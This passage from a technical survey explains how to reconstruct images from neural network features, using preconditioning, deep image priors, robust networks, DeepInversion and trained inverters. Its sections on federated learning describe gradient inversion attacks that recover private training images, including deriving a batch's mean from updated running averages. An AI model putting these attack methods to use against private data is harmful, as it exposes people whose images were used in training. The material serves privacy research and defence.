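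Plug-In Inversion is a good choice for seeing what an unfamiliar classifier associates with a class, but a poor one for recovering a particular photograph, because ColorShift makes the colours unreliable and the growing patch puts the object in the middle wherever it was in the original. Ghiasi and colleagues also used its output as the starting image for DeepInversion, which matches feature statistics, and got more natural colours while largely keeping the layout. Some work on transformers still uses penalties, such as the smoothness penalty in *Patch Rebirth* (2025).

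### Fourier coefficients and coarse-to-fine search

Write the picture as x = Az, where A is an invertible matrix, and run gradient descent on z instead of x. By the chain rule, a step of size η then changes the picture by

−η AAᵀ ∇ₓE.

The set of best pictures is the same as before, but the search moves towards it in a different direction. This is called preconditioning.

When many pictures fit equally well, preconditioning also changes which one the search finds. In the earlier example, y = x₁ + x₂ with a target of 2, a search from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1). If the search instead runs over z₁ and z₂, with x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₂/2, each step moves x₂ only a quarter as far as x₁, and the search ends at (1.6, 0.4). That is the exact match with the smallest value of x₁² + 4x₂². The change of variables therefore acts like a weighted norm penalty, but without moving the answer off the preimage.

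Olah and colleagues apply this to the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves of different frequencies. In photographs, a wave's strength is roughly proportional to 1/f, where f is its frequency. They rescale the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy, roughly x_f = z_f / f. A wave with ten times the frequency then grows a hundred times more slowly for the same gradient. They also remove the correlations between colours, which they measure on the training set, so the method uses a little data.

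For a linear network and a blank starting image, the argument from the two-number example shows that plain gradient descent ends at the exact match with the smallest sum of f²|x_f|². This sum is essentially the total variation penalty with β = 2. The correspondence is only approximate in practice, because real networks are not linear and Olah and colleagues used the optimiser Adam, which adjusts the step size for each variable. Still, it shows that a search over Fourier coefficients favours smooth images even without a smoothness term in the objective.

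Olah and colleagues were unsure whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also regularises it. The pictures kept improving the longer they ran the search, which suggests that ordinary descent is merely slow. But preconditioning also reduced high-frequency patterns when they used no other regularisation. It should do both in a many-to-one network, for the same reason as in the two-number example. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) adds that an objective may have many separate minima, and that a change of variables alters the size of the region of starting points that leads to each.

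Blurring the gradient before each step has a similar effect. Baust and colleagues use a filter that multiplies the gradient's component at frequency ω by 1/(1 + γω²), where γ sets the amount of smoothing. In the earlier test, where a second classifier labelled the reconstructions, this filter did about as well as total variation, scoring 43.5% for images from VGG19 and 4.5% for those from DenseNet121. Smoothing the picture as well as the gradient gave the best DenseNet121 result but cut the VGG19 score to 13.8%, so the best amount of smoothing depends on the network even without an explicit penalty.

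Searching over Fourier coefficients adds little computation, so it is a sensible default for pixel searches. However, it only slows the growth of fine patterns, which can still build up if successive gradients point the same way. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) instead fixes the strength of each frequency and searches only over the phases, which determine where the waves line up. This prevents an excess of fine detail, but the search cannot reach the original photograph if the strengths of its frequencies differ from the fixed values.

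Coarse-to-fine search, as in Plug-In Inversion, prevents fine noise in the early stages because a small image has too few pixels to represent it. Layout mistakes can persist, however, because the later stages mostly refine what is already there.

### The deep image prior

Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, generate the picture with a convolutional network g whose weights θ start at random values. The network receives a fixed block of noise z, and the search changes only the weights:

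minimise ‖Φ(g_θ(z)) − Φ₀‖² over θ.

The generator is not trained on photographs beforehand. Its default version has about two million weights, 13 times the number of values in a 224 by 224 colour picture, and it can reproduce almost any image, including noise. Because the architecture excludes so little, the prior comes from the order in which gradient descent reaches different images. When Ulyanov and colleagues fitted the generator to four targets, it reproduced a photograph and a noisy copy of it quickly, but took much longer to fit white noise or a photograph with its pixels scrambled.

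In *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators*, Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2019) trace this to upsampling. A generator repeatedly enlarges small grids of features, usually by interpolating between neighbours, which acts as a fixed smoothing filter. A small change in the weights therefore alters broad patterns in the picture much more than fine ones. Near the starting weights, the generator behaves like the matrix A above, with large singular values for low frequencies and small ones for high frequencies.

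Suppose the target is a clean signal plus noise. After τ steps, gradient descent has fitted approximately the fraction

1 − (1 − ησᵢ²)^τ

of the target's component at frequency i, where σᵢ is the singular value for that frequency. Let ησ² be 0.1 for a coarse pattern and 0.001 for a fine one. After 50 steps the generator has fitted 99.5% of the coarse pattern and 5% of the fine one. After 5,000 steps it has fitted 99% of the fine one too. Photographs consist mainly of low frequencies, while white noise is spread evenly over all of them, so stopping early keeps most of the photograph and leaves out most of the noise.

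Heckel and Soltanolkotabi prove a version of this for a two-layer generator and a signal made up of the p lowest of n frequencies. If fitting stops at the right time, the squared error is at most a constant times p/n times the noise energy. The theorem covers only smooth signals, but their experiments support the explanation in deeper networks. Generators with fixed smoothing filters fitted a test image much faster than they fitted noise. Generators with only learned filters fitted the image slightly faster than noise, and the difference vanished as the generators grew larger.

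The stopping time therefore acts as a penalty weight. On a photograph with heavy JPEG compression, Ulyanov and colleagues' generator had removed most of the compression artefacts after 2,400 steps but had reproduced them by 50,000. Running network inversion for too long causes a similar problem even if the target features contain no noise, because the picture can pick up fine patterns that reduce the last of the mismatch. Since the original isn't available for comparison, a practical solution is to choose the number of steps by testing on photographs one already has, using the same network and layer.

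For AlexNet, the deep image prior gave much clearer reconstructions than total variation, especially at the first two fully connected layers, where total variation left noisy images. Ulyanov and colleagues also judged its reconstructions more informative than those of a trained inverter, which tended towards an average image. Both comparisons rest on example pictures, without error figures. A longer version, Ulyanov (2017), reports a similar improvement on VGG-19. For images that maximise a class score, the benefit was clear on AlexNet but less so on VGG-16. The longer version also compares priors numerically on a different inverse problem, enlarging five small pictures fourfold. The average PSNR was 26.6 dB with no prior, 28.9 dB with total variation and 29.9 dB with the deep image prior.

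This method suits a researcher who wants cleaner pictures without the influence of a training set and has only a few images to invert, since each takes several minutes on a graphics processor. The prior contains no knowledge of objects, so when part of a picture is missing, the generator extends textures from the visible part. This works for grass but not for a missing face. A reconstruction may likewise contain repeated texture where the features carry little information. The results also depend on the learning rate and the architecture. Shortcut connections between layers, which help many other networks, made the prior much worse at filling holes.

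*DeepRED* (2019) supplements the untrained generator by bringing back an explicit penalty, based on a denoising algorithm. When realism matters more than independence from training data, a pretrained generator is the natural replacement, as in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (2025).

### Inverting an adversarially trained network

The methods so far change the search and leave the network alone. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, keep the plain pixel search and change the network. They use adversarial training, which minimises

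E[ max L(x + δ, y) ], with the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where δ is the perturbation and ε the limit on its size. They used ε = 3 with pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 picture, that is a change of about two brightness levels out of 256.

They then inverted the last layer before the logits in a robust ResNet-50 and a standard one. Both searches started from the same photographs, aimed at the features of the same targets, and used no regulariser. The robust network's results shared the targets' main visual features but did not match them exactly. The standard network's results often still looked like the starting photographs. When the searches started from Gaussian noise, the robust network again gave recognisable reconstructions, while the standard network gave meaningless ones. The robust network's reconstructions were recognisable even for objects from classes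 absent from its training data.

Robustness lowers accuracy on ordinary images. On ImageNet, it fell from 76.1% to 57.9%. The method is also limited to people who can choose the network, because inverting a robust network does not show what a standard network already in use retains.

### Do robust features keep more of the image?

Robust features may give clearer reconstructions because they retain more of the picture, or they may retain no more but have gradients that are easier to follow. Counting dimensions doesn't distinguish these explanations, because both ResNet-50 networks reduce 150,528 input numbers to 2,048, leaving at least 148,480 free directions.

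Engstrom and colleagues also ran the search with a limit on how far it could move from the starting photograph. With the standard network, it came close to the target features without moving far. A problem with gradients can't explain this result, since the search found a false match, as Jacobsen and colleagues' search on ResNet-152 had. With the robust network, the search could not match the target until it was allowed to move much further than ε.

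This shows that robust training removes many false matches close to the starting image, but it doesn't show that the features contain more detail. If features change by at most K per unit of distance in the image, closing a gap of D between two sets of features requires moving the image by at least D/K. Robust training tends to lower K, so it pushes false matches further away whether or not the features contain more detail.

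Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) provide a better test in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*. They trained identical decoders to turn robust and standard features back into images. The AlexNet decoders in the table learned only from pixel errors, so no gradient passed through the network being inverted. The other decoders also learned from feature errors, whose gradient does pass through that network.

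| Network and data | Accuracy, standard → robust | Decoder's PSNR, standard → robust |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 53.7% → 39.8% | 17.6 → 19.9 dB |
| VGG-16, 143 ImageNet classes | 65.0% → 48.7% | 18.4 → 21.1 dB |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.8% → 89.4% | 17.4 → 22.1 dB |

The AlexNet gain of 2.3 dB corresponds to roughly 40% less squared error, and easier gradients through AlexNet can't explain it. A decoder of this size can recover more of the picture from robust features than from standard ones. A larger decoder might extract more from the standard features, so the result doesn't show how much information those features contain.

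Another of their experiments shows why this caveat matters. They enlarged test images tenfold, which gives the network many more features for the same content. With decoders trained on images of normal size, PSNR rose from 17.2 to 24.0 dB for robust features but fell from 15.1 to 13.1 dB for standard ones. The fall probably occurred because the decoder could not handle features unlike those it was trained on, not because the standard features contained less information about the picture. The best-supported conclusion is that robust training puts visible content into a form that both gradient searches and decoders can use more easily. Whether it also increases the total amount of information remains open.

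More robustness does not always improve reconstructions. When Rojas-Gomez and colleagues trained AlexNet against stronger attacks, PSNR kept rising slightly, but LPIPS was best at a moderate attack strength and worsened beyond it. When they added a loss that rewards realistic images, the robust features gave a slightly worse LPIPS than the standard ones (0.567 against 0.547), despite a higher PSNR.

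Recent studies still use adversarially trained networks, mainly to study invariances. Tests by Lukas and colleagues in 2025 showed that a clean picture from such a network still needs to be checked against the original or with an independent classifier. Robust training can also make private images easier to recover, as discussed in a later section.

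## Matching feature statistics stored in the network

Many convolutional networks contain a summary of their training images. Each batch normalisation layer stores a mean and a variance for every channel in the same file as the weights, so anyone who has the network can read them. A search can use these numbers as a prior by favouring images whose features have similar means and variances. Unlike the penalties and untrained generators of the last two sections, these statistics contain information about objects because they come from photographs of them.

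### What batch normalisation stores

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the layer to make training faster. It usually sits between a convolution and its ReLU and treats each channel separately. During training, it computes the channel's mean μ and variance σ² over all images and positions in the current batch, then replaces each value z with

γ(z − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

Training adjusts γ and β along with the weights, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

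The output for one image therefore depends on the other images in the batch. That is undesirable once the network is in use, so Ioffe and Szegedy switch to fixed values after training. Most software obtains these from a running average, which it updates after every training batch:

m ← (1 − ρ)m + ρμ,

and likewise for the stored variance v. With the usual ρ of 0.1, the last 44 batches make up 99% of the stored values. If each batch has 256 images, that is about 11,000 images, enough for fairly stable averages in most channels.

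### The DeepInversion objective

Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, turned these stored values into a penalty and called the method DeepInversion. The search starts from a batch of noise images x, assigns a class to each, and minimises

L(x, y) + α₁V(x) + α₂N(x) + α₃R(x),

R(x) = Σ ( ‖μₗ(x) − mₗ‖ + ‖σₗ²(x) − vₗ‖ ), summed over the layers l.

L is the cross-entropy loss for the chosen classes y, V is total variation, and N is the Euclidean norm of the images. In the new term R, the vectors μₗ(x) and σₗ²(x) contain the mean and variance of every channel in layer l over the candidate batch, and mₗ and vₗ are the corresponding values stored in the network. As in the search for a single class score, there is no original image to recover.

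Yin and colleagues justify R by assuming that the features follow a Gaussian distribution, which is fully described by its mean and variance. Like FID, R compares summary statistics of a set of images with those of real images. But R treats each channel separately, so it leaves out the correlations between features that FID includes.

### One channel, worked through

Suppose that a channel has a stored mean of 0.5 and a stored variance of 1.0, and that a candidate batch has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.4. With squared differences, the penalty is

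(0.9 − 0.5)² + (0.4 − 1.0)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52.

DeepInversion's norms are not squared, so its penalty for this channel alone would be 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. The best match is the same with or without squaring. One way to reach it is to replace each value z with 0.5 + 1.58(z − 0.9), which moves the mean to 0.5 and multiplies the variance by 2.5. This preserves the ranking of the images in this channel, which the penalty does not constrain because it depends only on the mean and variance.

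Very different batches can therefore have the same statistics. For example, if a channel has one value for each of four images, the values (0, 2, 0, 2) have mean 1 and variance 1, and so do (1 − √2, 1, 1, 1 + √2), or about (−0.41, 1, 1, 2.41). The channel responds strongly to two images and not at all to the others in the first batch, while the second batch has two average responses and two extreme ones. Every set of four values with this mean and variance lies on the surface of a sphere of radius 2, and the penalty is zero everywhere on that surface.

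Adding channels and layers narrows the search but does not identify an input. ResNet-50 stores a mean and a variance for each of its 26,560 channels with batch normalisation, which gives 53,120 statistics. DeepInversion's batches for this network held 1,216 pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 183 million numbers. Even if every statistic gave an independent equation, together they would remove only 0.03% of the free dimensions.

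### Why the penalty constrains a batch

The stored values describe the training set as a whole, and a typical image need not match them. Suppose a channel that responds to fur has the value 2 everywhere in half of the training images and 0 everywhere in the rest. The stored mean and variance are then both 1, and a batch of two furry images and two others matches them exactly. A single furry image has mean 2 and variance 0, so it receives a squared penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, even though it is an ordinary training image. A patchwork with fur over half its area receives no penalty. Applying R to a single image can therefore push it towards a mixture of everything in the training set.

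The statistics of a small batch also vary by chance. If a channel has variance 1 and each image contributes one independent value, the squared difference between the mean of B real images and the stored mean averages 1/B, which is 0.25 for four images and about 0.0008 for 1,216. A small batch of real photographs therefore has a noticeable penalty, and a search that reduces this penalty to zero fits the statistics too closely.

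The mixture of classes in the batch should also resemble that of the training data, since a batch of only dogs would not be expected to have the average statistics of 1,000 classes. The penalty applies to the whole batch, so an unusual value in one image can offset an unusual value in another, and a low R does not guarantee that any particular image is realistic.

### Image quality and training without data

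DeepInversion's images were much better than those from earlier pixel searches. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they had an Inception score of 60.6, compared with 6.2 for DeepDream, which used only norm and total variation penalties. BigGAN, a generative model trained on the real photographs, scored at least 178. Other classifiers also recognised DeepInversion's images. VGG-11 gave the intended label to 80.1% of them, compared with 6.7% of DeepDream's.

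The main purpose was distillation, in which a new student network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing teacher network. Distillation normally requires the training images or similar ones. Yin and colleagues used synthetic images instead, and measured each term's contribution on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student.

| Terms used to make the images | Student's accuracy on real images |
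|---|---|
| Class loss only | 13.6% |
| Adding norm and total variation | 30.0% |
| Adding stored statistics | 91.4% |
| Adding a reward for disagreement between teacher and student | 93.3% |
| (Teacher) | 95.4% |

Matching the statistics accounts for most of the gain. The last term makes the images more varied by favouring those that the teacher classifies confidently and the student does not.

A new ResNet-50 trained on 140,000 synthetic images reached 73.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.3% for its teacher. That run lasted 250 passes through the data and blended pairs of training images. After a standard run of 90 passes, the student reached 68.0%. Training on 127,000 unlabelled photographs from another collection, MS COCO, worked better, giving 72.3% after the same number of passes. The synthetic images are still a good substitute when no photographs are available.

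Yin and colleagues also acknowledge that the images tend to share colours and simplified backgrounds. They suggest that the classifier keeps little information about backgrounds, or that starting every search from the same kind of noise limits the variety. Generating 215,000 images took 2,800 hours of graphics processor time. Starting at half resolution cut this by a factor of about ten.

### Recovering images from shared gradients

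In federated learning, several parties train one network without pooling their data. Each party, or client, computes the gradient of the loss on its own images and sends it to a central server. A gradient inversion attack searches for images that produce the same gradient.

A gradient contains far more numbers than a set of features. For ResNet-50, it has about 25 million values, one per weight, while a batch of eight pictures has 1.2 million pixel values. Even so, more than one input may match the gradient. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (2021) cites earlier work on "twin data", different inputs with exactly the same gradient, which exist even for large models.

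*See through Gradients* (Yin, Mallya and colleagues, 2021) added DeepInversion's penalties to the gradient mismatch. Its method, GradInversion, first infers the classes in the batch from the last layer's gradient, which is usually possible if no two images share a class. It then runs the search from several random starts. The resulting pictures often show the same object in slightly different places, so the method aligns them, averages them, and penalises each picture for departing from the average.

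GradInversion can match either the averages stored in the network or the mean and variance of the private batch, which clients in some systems send with the gradient. Yin and colleagues compared both with DeepInversion, which received the correct classes but no gradient. The table gives the results for eight ImageNet pictures. Spectrum distance compares how strong each spatial frequency is, and lower is better.

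| Method | Spectrum distance | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | 0.706 | 10.0 dB | 1.351 |
| DeepInversion | 0.238 | 10.1 dB | 0.728 |
| GradInversion, stored averages | 0.232 | 11.2 dB | 0.633 |
| GradInversion, private batch's statistics | 0.175 | 12.9 dB | 0.484 |

DeepInversion shows what the prior can do when only the classes are known. Its pictures have almost as natural a spectrum as those in the next row, but pixel for pixel they are hardly closer to the private originals than noise is. Their LPIPS is much better than that of noise, even though they have little visible connection to the originals. A realistic appearance and a moderately good LPIPS are therefore weak evidence that an attack has recovered anything.

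In the last row, the penalty is more than a prior. Its target statistics were computed from the private images, so matching them adds observations about those images. GradInversion's best-known results use this version. With batches of 48, about 28% of the reconstructions were closer, in a network's feature space, to their own original than to any other image in the dataset.

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, tested how much an earlier attack depended on the private batch's statistics. When they withheld those statistics and used the final stored averages as a penalty instead, the attack still recovered much of a batch of 16 small CIFAR-10 pictures, though with less detail. It produced nothing recognisable for a single ImageNet picture.

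Withholding the batch's statistics does not help if the client sends its updated running averages. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, note that the server knows the old average, because it sent that value to the client, and can solve the update rule for the batch mean:

μ = (m_new − 0.9 m_old)/0.1 = 10 m_new − 9 m_old.

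If the old mean was 0.50 and the client returns 0.54, the private batch had a mean of 5.4 − 4.5 = 0.9. A similar formula gives the variance. The calculation is exact for one training step with a known ρ.

Valadi and colleagues found that most modern ImageNet networks resisted the attack, even under assumptions that favoured the attacker. They attacked one picture at a time, supplied the correct label, and, for networks without stored statistics, used statistics from other images instead. Only Swin-T, a transformer, yielded a partly recognisable picture, and adding a second picture to the batch reduced the reconstruction to near noise. They tested only one target picture per setting and excluded learned priors, so the result does not show that these networks are safe from attackers with a good image generator.

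### Subspace constraints without batch normalisation

Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, offer extra information for networks without batch normalisation, provided that they have fully connected layers. Let hᵢ be the input to such a layer for image i, and let δᵢⱼ be the derivative of the loss with respect to unit j's pre-activation for that image. The gradients of the unit's weights and bias are

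rⱼ = Σᵢ δᵢⱼhᵢ and sⱼ = Σᵢ δᵢⱼ.

Dividing rⱼ by sⱼ gives a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights that add up to one, though some may be negative. With one image in the batch, the result is the input itself. With two, it is a point on the straight line through both inputs.

For example, let the inputs be (1, 0) and (0, 2). A unit with δ values of 0.3 and 0.1 has r = (0.3, 0.2) and s = 0.4, which gives the point (0.75, 0.5). A second unit with δ values of 0.2 and −0.1 gives (2, −2). These two points determine the line through the inputs, but not where on it the inputs lie.

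In general, B inputs lie in a flat set of at most B − 1 dimensions. An attacker can estimate this set if enough units have nonzero gradients. For 16 CIFAR-10 pictures, this reduces the search from 3,072 numbers per picture to 15. Bouros and Liavas either search only inside this set or penalise the distance from it, and they do the same for the inputs of later layers. They still minimise the gradient mismatch and, for images, total variation. The constraint follows from the gradients and requires no assumptions about what photographs look like, so it makes better use of the observation without changing the prior.

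On batches of 64 CIFAR-10 pictures and a three-layer ReLU network, the best version had an LPIPS of 0.206, better than the 0.286 of the Cocktail Party Attack, an earlier method that separates the mixed inputs of one layer. On 32 Tiny-ImageNet pictures, it did worse than the earlier method, 0.366 against 0.182, because ten or fewer units were active in the second layer and the set could not be estimated. With leaky ReLU, which avoids inactive units, it reached 0.037.

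For the convolutional network VGG-16, the method recovers only the features entering the first fully connected layer, and getting an image still requires inverting those features. Without the labels, the earlier attack recovered these features better for batches of 32 or more. All the averages come from five batches, and Bouros and Liavas did not test transformers.

### Substitutes for transformers

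Most transformers use layer normalisation, which stores no statistics, so DeepInversion's penalty has no target. Plug-In Inversion does without statistics. Researchers have also proposed several replacements for them, many intended for quantisation, which rounds a network's numbers to a few bits to save memory and computation. Quantisation needs sample images to choose the rounding ranges, but the original data may be unavailable.

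The most direct replacement is to compute the missing statistics from real data. *InvCoSS* (2025), a method for medical images, runs the whole training set through the finished transformer once and saves the means and variances of its features. *Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning* (2025) does something similar for CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. This restores the prior almost completely but requires suitable images, so it helps an owner who plans to delete the data later but not an outsider who has only the weights. An attacker can instead use statistics from other images, as Valadi and colleagues did, or from a convolutional network, as did GradViT, a 2022 attack they cite that reconstructed images from a transformer's gradients.

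Other methods rely on a property of the transformer's own features that distinguishes photographs from noise. PSAQ-ViT (2022) computes the cosine similarity between the features of every pair of image patches and favours images in which these similarities vary widely, as measured by their entropy.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Entropy*, object that varied similarities do not imply varied features. Four vectors in a plane, at angles of 0, 20, 50 and 90 degrees, have six different similarities but span only two dimensions, while four mutually perpendicular vectors span four dimensions even though all their similarities are zero. They observed that the similarity matrix has a higher rank (more independent directions) for photographs than for noise. Their method, RankQ-ViT, raises the rank by making each patch's features similar to those of the same patch in a slightly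 altered picture and different from those of other patches.

They tested the effect on DeiT-S, a small vision transformer with an accuracy of 79.9%, using 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Images made with the class loss alone gave a quantised accuracy of 76.6%, PSAQ-ViT's losses gave 76.9%, and the complete new method gave 77.9%. With none of the losses, accuracy was 13.3%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from optimising the images at all, and the choice of prior adds about one percentage point. This differs sharply from the CIFAR-10 distillation results, where the stored statistics made most of the difference. Calibrating a quantised network is much easier than training a new one, so these accuracies don't show that the images resemble the training data.

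Several recent methods rely on the class loss and change how the search proceeds. *DFQ-ViT* (2025) makes easy samples before hard ones, and *Sparse Model Inversion* (2025) stops optimising patches that carry little information about the class, which leaves parts of the picture blank. *Selective Coupling of Decoupled Informative Regions* (2026) focuses on the informative regions of synthetic images and how the transformer attends to them. *Joint Post-Training Quantization of Vision Transformers with Learned Prompt-Guided Data Generation* (2026) instead learns several prompts per class to guide image generation. None of these replacements gives an outsider a direct record of the training images' features, as batch normalisation does.

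### What the statistics reveal about the training data

Papers on DeepInversion and its successors call the methods "data-free" because they need no images, but the methods do use statistics that contain information about the training data. DeepInversion's success shows that this information is useful. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) describes the statistics as a strong prior and recommends treating any statistics that clients and servers exchange as compromised. *Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment*, by contrast, describes its saved means and standard deviations as highly compressed and free of identifiable information.

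The number of images behind the averages largely decides which view is right. In an average over a million images, one picture has a weight of one millionth. In an average over a single picture, the statistics describe that picture alone. Averages over large datasets can also be revealing if someone publishes two versions. Suppose that a channel's mean is m over N images and m′ after one more image joins the set, with the weights unchanged. Then

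(N + 1)m′ − Nm

is exactly the new image's mean in that channel. Repeating this for every channel gives a set of features to invert. A hospital that recomputes and releases its statistics after each new patient would therefore reveal far more than one that releases them once.

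## Training a second network to invert the first

Every search described so far starts over for each image. The alternative is to run many images through the network, record the features of each, and train a second network to turn features back into images. This second network, the inverter, needs no penalty term or stored statistics, because it learns its prior from the training images. It also needs no gradients from the first network, so someone who can only submit images and see their features can still train one.

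In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a separate convolutional inverter on ImageNet photographs for each layer of AlexNet. Training took a long time, but a trained inverter needed about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with the 6 seconds they quote for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search.

### Why squared error gives blur

The inverter g minimises the average of ‖x − g(Φ₀)‖² over pairs of an image x and its features Φ₀. For any fixed Φ₀, this error splits into two parts:

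E[‖x − g(Φ₀)‖² | Φ₀] = E[‖x − m‖² | Φ₀] + ‖m − g(Φ₀)‖², where m = E[x | Φ₀].

Only the second part depends on g, and it is zero when g(Φ₀) = m. The best inverter therefore returns the conditional mean, the average of all images with those features, weighted by how common each one is.

Suppose the network computes y = x², the observed output is 1, and x is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The conditional mean of x is 0. Its squared error is 1 whichever value is true, and no other guess has a lower average squared error. But 0 isn't a possible input, and the network maps it to 0 instead of 1.

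The average of the photographs that match a given set of features is blurry. If the features determine the position of an edge only to within a few pixels, the average contains the edge at every possible position. Dosovitskiy and Brox used the amount of blur to measure how much the features leave undetermined. Their reconstructions from AlexNet's logits were blurry but had roughly the right colours and showed large objects in the right places, so the last layer retains more information about colour and position than one might expect.

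Even a convincing detail in a reconstruction can come from the prior. One inverter was trained to produce colour pictures from HOG features computed on greyscale ones. It often coloured sky, sea and grass correctly, left some areas grey, and occasionally chose a wrong colour. The features contained no colour, so the correct colours came from what the inverter had learned about how such things usually look.

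### Accuracy against realism

An inverter could instead draw at random from the posterior. In the example, it would answer −1 or +1 with equal probability. Half of its answers would be exactly right and half would have a squared error of 4, so the average is 2, twice that of the conditional mean. But every answer would be a possible input with the right feature. (Always answering +1 also has an average error of 2, but it hides the other possibility.)

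The factor of two holds in general because, given the features, the true image and the sampled one are independent draws from the same distribution. The expected squared distance between two such draws is twice the variance. Doubling the squared error lowers PSNR by 10 log₁₀ 2, or about 3 dB.

In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved more generally that when the original can't be recovered exactly, there is a limit beyond which lower average error means less realistic outputs. They measure realism by the distance between the distribution of an algorithm's outputs and that of natural images, which determines how well an ideal observer could tell the two apart. The result holds for any measure of error, so replacing PSNR with LPIPS doesn't remove the conflict. Returning the most probable image doesn't remove it either. In their test on noisy images of digits,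 a small share of which were blank, the most probable reconstruction was blank more often as the noise grew.

Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, derived the exact limit for squared error. Let D* be the error of the conditional mean, and let P* be the root-mean-square distance one would have to move its outputs to give them the distribution of real images. The lowest possible error for outputs at a distance P from that distribution is

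D(P) = D* + (P* − P)², for P up to P*.

In the example, D* and P* are both 1, so perfectly realistic answers have an error of at least 2, which posterior sampling achieves. Realism often adds less error. If one observes y = x + noise, where x and the noise are independent Gaussians of variance 1, posterior sampling has an error of 1, while the estimate y/√2 has the same distribution as x and an error of 0.59.

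That reduction in error disappears if the features are noise-free and the reconstruction has to match them. Suppose an inverter's outputs have the distribution of real images and also reproduce the target features exactly. The outputs and their features then have the same joint distribution as real images and theirs, so the inverter is sampling from the posterior. Its squared error is therefore twice the smallest possible.

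### Adding feature and adversarial losses

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, gave up some pixel accuracy for sharper images. Writing g for the reconstruction, their new loss is

λ₁‖C(g) − C(x)‖² − λ₂ log D(g) + λ₃‖g − x‖².

C computes features in a comparison network, usually the last convolutional layer of AlexNet itself. D is a discriminator, a network trained at the same time to estimate the probability that an image is real, so the second term rewards realistic reconstructions. Reconstructions were very noisy when this term was removed, and when the first term was removed they were sharp but did not show the objects in the original. The pixel term mainly made training more stable.

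The table gives errors for AlexNet's first fully connected layer, as a percentage of the average distance between two different test images.

| Method | Error in the image | Error in the features |
|---|---|---|
| Mahendran and Vedaldi's search | 80% | 19% |
| Inverter, pixel loss only | 46% | 79% |
| Inverter, all three losses | 55% | 48% |

The inverter trained with only a pixel loss has the lowest pixel error, but the features of its output are nearly as far from the target as those of an unrelated photograph. The guess of 0 for y = x² similarly had the wrong feature. The search produces images whose features are close to the target but whose pixel error is large. Dosovitskiy and Brox illustrate the weakness of pixel error with a picture of black and white stripes. Measured in pixels, a plain grey picture is half as far from the original as the same stripes shifted by one stripe's width.

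Their inverter returns one image for each feature vector. They point out that giving it random noise as a second input would not make its outputs vary, because the training data contain only one image per feature vector and the loss does not reward varied outputs.

### Sampling many inputs for one code

Nash, Kushman and Williams (2019), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, got variety by changing the loss. Their inverter produces a probability distribution over images, one pixel value at a time:

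p(x | Φ₀) = Π p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, Φ₀).

Training minimises −log p(x | Φ₀) for the true images. In the example, the best distribution gives −1 and +1 a probability of ½ each and has a loss of log 2. A model that gives +1 all the probability has an infinite loss whenever the true value is −1. Training therefore favours distributions that cover every possible input for a code, even when each code is paired with only one image. Squared error is the special case in which the distribution is a Gaussian with the same fixed variance in every direction.

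Samples can show details that an average hides. Nash and colleagues trained classifiers on digits placed at random positions, sizes and angles on a larger canvas. One classifier used global pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each feature over all positions. Its squared-error reconstructions were very blurry. The samples showed digits in varying positions but with the original's style and rotation, so the classifier had mainly lost the position. Nash and colleagues estimate from the inverters' losses that pooling removed about 4.5 nats of information, equivalent to a choice among roughly 90 equally likely positions.

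They also ran samples back through the classifier to check how closely their features matched the target. For CIFAR-10 pictures, first-layer samples were about ten times closer to the target than the nearest training image was. For the fully connected layer, samples were further from the target than the nearest training image was (0.74 compared with 0.53). So the inverter was not sampling the true posterior at that depth, and some of the variety in its samples was error rather than real ambiguity.

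One can also train a generator without any pairs. In *Network Inversion and Its Applications*, Suhail, Tang and Sethi (2024) froze a classifier and trained a generator to make images that the classifier assigns to a chosen class. Suhail and Sethi (2025) report in *Network Inversion of Convolutional Neural Nets* that the class loss alone leads to mode collapse, in which the generator makes nearly the same image every time, so they penalise similar features within a batch. The classifier labelled the resulting images confidently, although they were unlike anything in its training data. The method can expose inputs that a classifier should reject, but it isn't designed to recover a particular picture.

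### Starting from a pretrained image generator

Newer inverters get most of their prior from a large image generator, such as a diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) freezes such a model and adds a ControlNet, a trainable copy of some of the model's blocks that receives the features and adjusts the model's calculations at every step. Different starting noise gives different images for the same features.

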